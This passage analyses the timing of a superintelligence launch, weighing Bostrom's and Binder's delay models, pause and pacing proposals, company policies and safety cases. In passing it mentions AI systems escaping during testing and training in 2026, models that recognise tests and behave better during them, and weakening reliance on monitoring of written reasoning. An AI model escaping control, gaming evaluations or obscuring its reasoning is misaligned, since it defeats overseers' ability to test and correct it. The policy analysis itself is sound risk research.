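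Bostrom also considers people who care less about the distant future, expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good, and dislike gambling with their lives. If launching superintelligence now had a 50% risk of killing everyone, and that risk fell by a tenth of its value each year, they should wait 8.4 years and then launch, even though the risk would still be 21%.

He expects delay to be most useful after the system has been built. Before then, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Afterwards they can test the system itself and use it to help with safety research. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the following year, so it nearly halves within 16 months. He therefore recommends moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing for a few months or years before releasing it fully.

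His model probably overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It spreads deaths evenly over time, so that 2.5% of people die each year. The actual rate is about 0.75% a year (170,000 deaths a day), because most people alive today will die much later. In the first years of waiting, about a third as many people would die as he assumes.

People also have conflicting interests that the average does not show. A healthy 20-year-old has less than a one in 1,000 chance of dying in the next year, so a year's delay would be well worthwhile for them if it reduced the risk of a disastrous launch by even one percentage point. Someone who is old or seriously ill might reasonably prefer to launch at once. Bostrom thinks society should perhaps give extra weight to those who are worse off, which would favour an earlier launch.

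*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only the interests of people who already exist. In a comment on the paper, someone who appears to be Bostrom says he wouldn't argue that this is the correct standpoint or the one he would endorse overall. The choice of standpoint makes a large difference. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, considers humanity's survival instead. In that model, people should wait until another year of safety research would raise the chance of a safe launch by no more than the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity.

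Under this rule, if a launch risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, people should wait about 29 years when other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction a year, and about eight years when they carry a 1% chance. Bostrom's model of life expectancy gives a wait of eight months. Two people who agree on how dangerous AI is and how fast it is getting safer could still disagree by decades about how long to wait, because only one of them counts future generations. Even so, Binder was surprised by how easily a launch risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

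In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position Häggström finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He says waiting would be more attractive if medical research were about to slow ageing dramatically, because people could then wait perhaps 50 years for safer AI and still expect to be alive. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely this is.

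### What delay could lose for good

In the worked example, waiting reduces the gain by a fixed fraction. This assumption is reasonable for profits and most economic growth. People who get a useful technology three years late miss three years of its benefits, but they can still enjoy it afterwards.

When people die of a disease that AI would have cured, the loss is unrecoverable for them and terrible for their families, but humanity survives and can still make the launch safer. Similarly, the lost Mars lander could not be recovered, but the space programme could continue. Delay takes away some people's only chance in exchange for a better chance for everyone else, and anyone who recommends delay should say so.

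A delay could also be unrecoverable for humanity if, in the meantime, a catastrophe struck that AI might have helped people stop or avoid, such as an engineered pandemic or a war. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the need for defences against other AI is the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. AI is becoming extremely good at breaking into computers, and he thinks people have only a short time to use the best models to secure critical systems. He adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

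A company can use an existing model to find weaknesses in hospital computers without training a more powerful one. Further training is easier to justify when defenders need abilities that existing models lack, and when they can use those abilities before attackers do.

Waiting could also lead to disaster if a rival launches a less safe system first. In the worked example with a loss of 10, suppose waiting adds an extra chance that a rival or another danger causes the same loss, and that launching now would prevent this. At a 5% chance, waiting is still worth 0.18, and it remains better than launching now until the chance reaches about 18%. Even then, launching would be a bad gamble too, so a developer facing that choice would have a strong reason to seek an agreement with the rival.

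Bostrom lists many ways a pause could make things worse. Governments might exempt military projects, and work might move to secret laboratories. If computer hardware kept improving during a pause, AI might advance suddenly when the pause ended. A pause that came too early might look pointless and leave people unwilling to try another when one would help most. An international ban might also become permanent, enforced by a totalitarian government.

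Most of these outcomes, like the collapse of a ban, are reversible in principle. Permanently losing the benefits of superintelligence would be an existential catastrophe if those benefits make up most of humanity's potential, but the loss would be permanent only if every later generation kept the ban. A launch that killed everyone would leave no later generation to reconsider. This favours waiting, though much less if waiting is likely to bring a war, a tyranny that nobody can remove or a less careful launch.

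### Rules for stopping and starting again

Anyone who waits needs to know what would end the wait. Bostrom models a developer who tests an AI system repeatedly as safety research advances, where more dangerous systems fail the tests more often. The best plan then depends on the test results, and the developer launches early if the system keeps passing and continues working on it if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthened the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduced the risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, it shortened the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raised the risk from 15% to 17%, because the developer could stop waiting sooner when a system looked safe. The model doesn't include an AI that recognises tests and behaves better during them.

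Anthropic's pledge to pause development once depended only on whether it had adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic still paused some riskier training by choice after that year's incidents.

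Bostrom finds a pause by the leading company relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he says it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. By his figures, a three-month pause just after a system is built would reduce a 20% risk to about 15%. That reduction would be worthwhile, but a rule that depends on a lead gives the least protection when the race is closest.

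Companies could get more time by slowing down together, which people often call "pacing", as in the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei, Anthropic's head, has called for an extra year or two, and published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. According to ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, promised to match it. Neither company can take the other two steps alone, and outside evaluators slow development only if someone acts on their findings.

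The value of an extra two years depends on how people use them. If safety research reduces a 50% risk by 1% a year, the risk will still be 49% after two years. At 10% a year, it will be about 40%, and at 50% a year it will be 12.5%. A fixed extension is easier to agree on than a standard of safety, but it may end before researchers have learned enough.

OpenAI has moved towards an earlier stopping point. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) states that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them robustly, and that safety research could help people decide whether the whole field should slow down. A rule about deployment wouldn't have prevented the escapes of 2026, which happened during testing and training. In *An Alien Mind* (6 September 2026), Pachocki applied the limit to development. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment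 and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards. He wants governments, international bodies or outside auditors to enforce those standards.

Pachocki thinks that OpenAI must automate AI research to stay at the frontier, though he doesn't think greatly accelerating it is the right choice for the research community as a whole. Fortune (2026) reports that on the day his essay appeared, OpenAI said its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. Pachocki's position is consistent if OpenAI can slow down only together with its rivals, but every leading company could give the same reason for not slowing down alone.

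Gândul's *Avertisment fără precedent din partea șefului cercetării OpenAI* reports that Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge objected to relying on a company's own AI agents in place of stricter regulation. It also reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI agreed with OpenAI's warnings but said they could look like self-interested hype unless the company explained its specific reasons for concern.

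OpenAI has also proposed that developers prepare a safety case before a frontier training run. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Developers would have to wait for evidence rather than for a set date, and the burden of proof would be on them to show that a run was safe, rather than on critics to show that it was dangerous.

Much of the best evidence arrives only after training. Pachocki describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them, and says researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model will apply its training in new situations. A safety case made before a run would therefore have to rely mainly on evidence from earlier models. He suggests building safety cases step by step as AI becomes more capable. Developers could do this by training in stages and making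 a new case before each one, so that they could cancel the next stage if the last one surprised them.

Those cases would still depend on people being able to see what a model is doing. OpenAI's main method is to read a model's written reasoning, but Pachocki says the company is steadily becoming less able to rely on it. In the worked example, this would mean that waiting exposes fewer unsafe systems and that a clean result is weaker evidence that a system is safe. Better monitoring would make any delay more useful, but for now developers largely decide for themselves when they have seen enough evidence.
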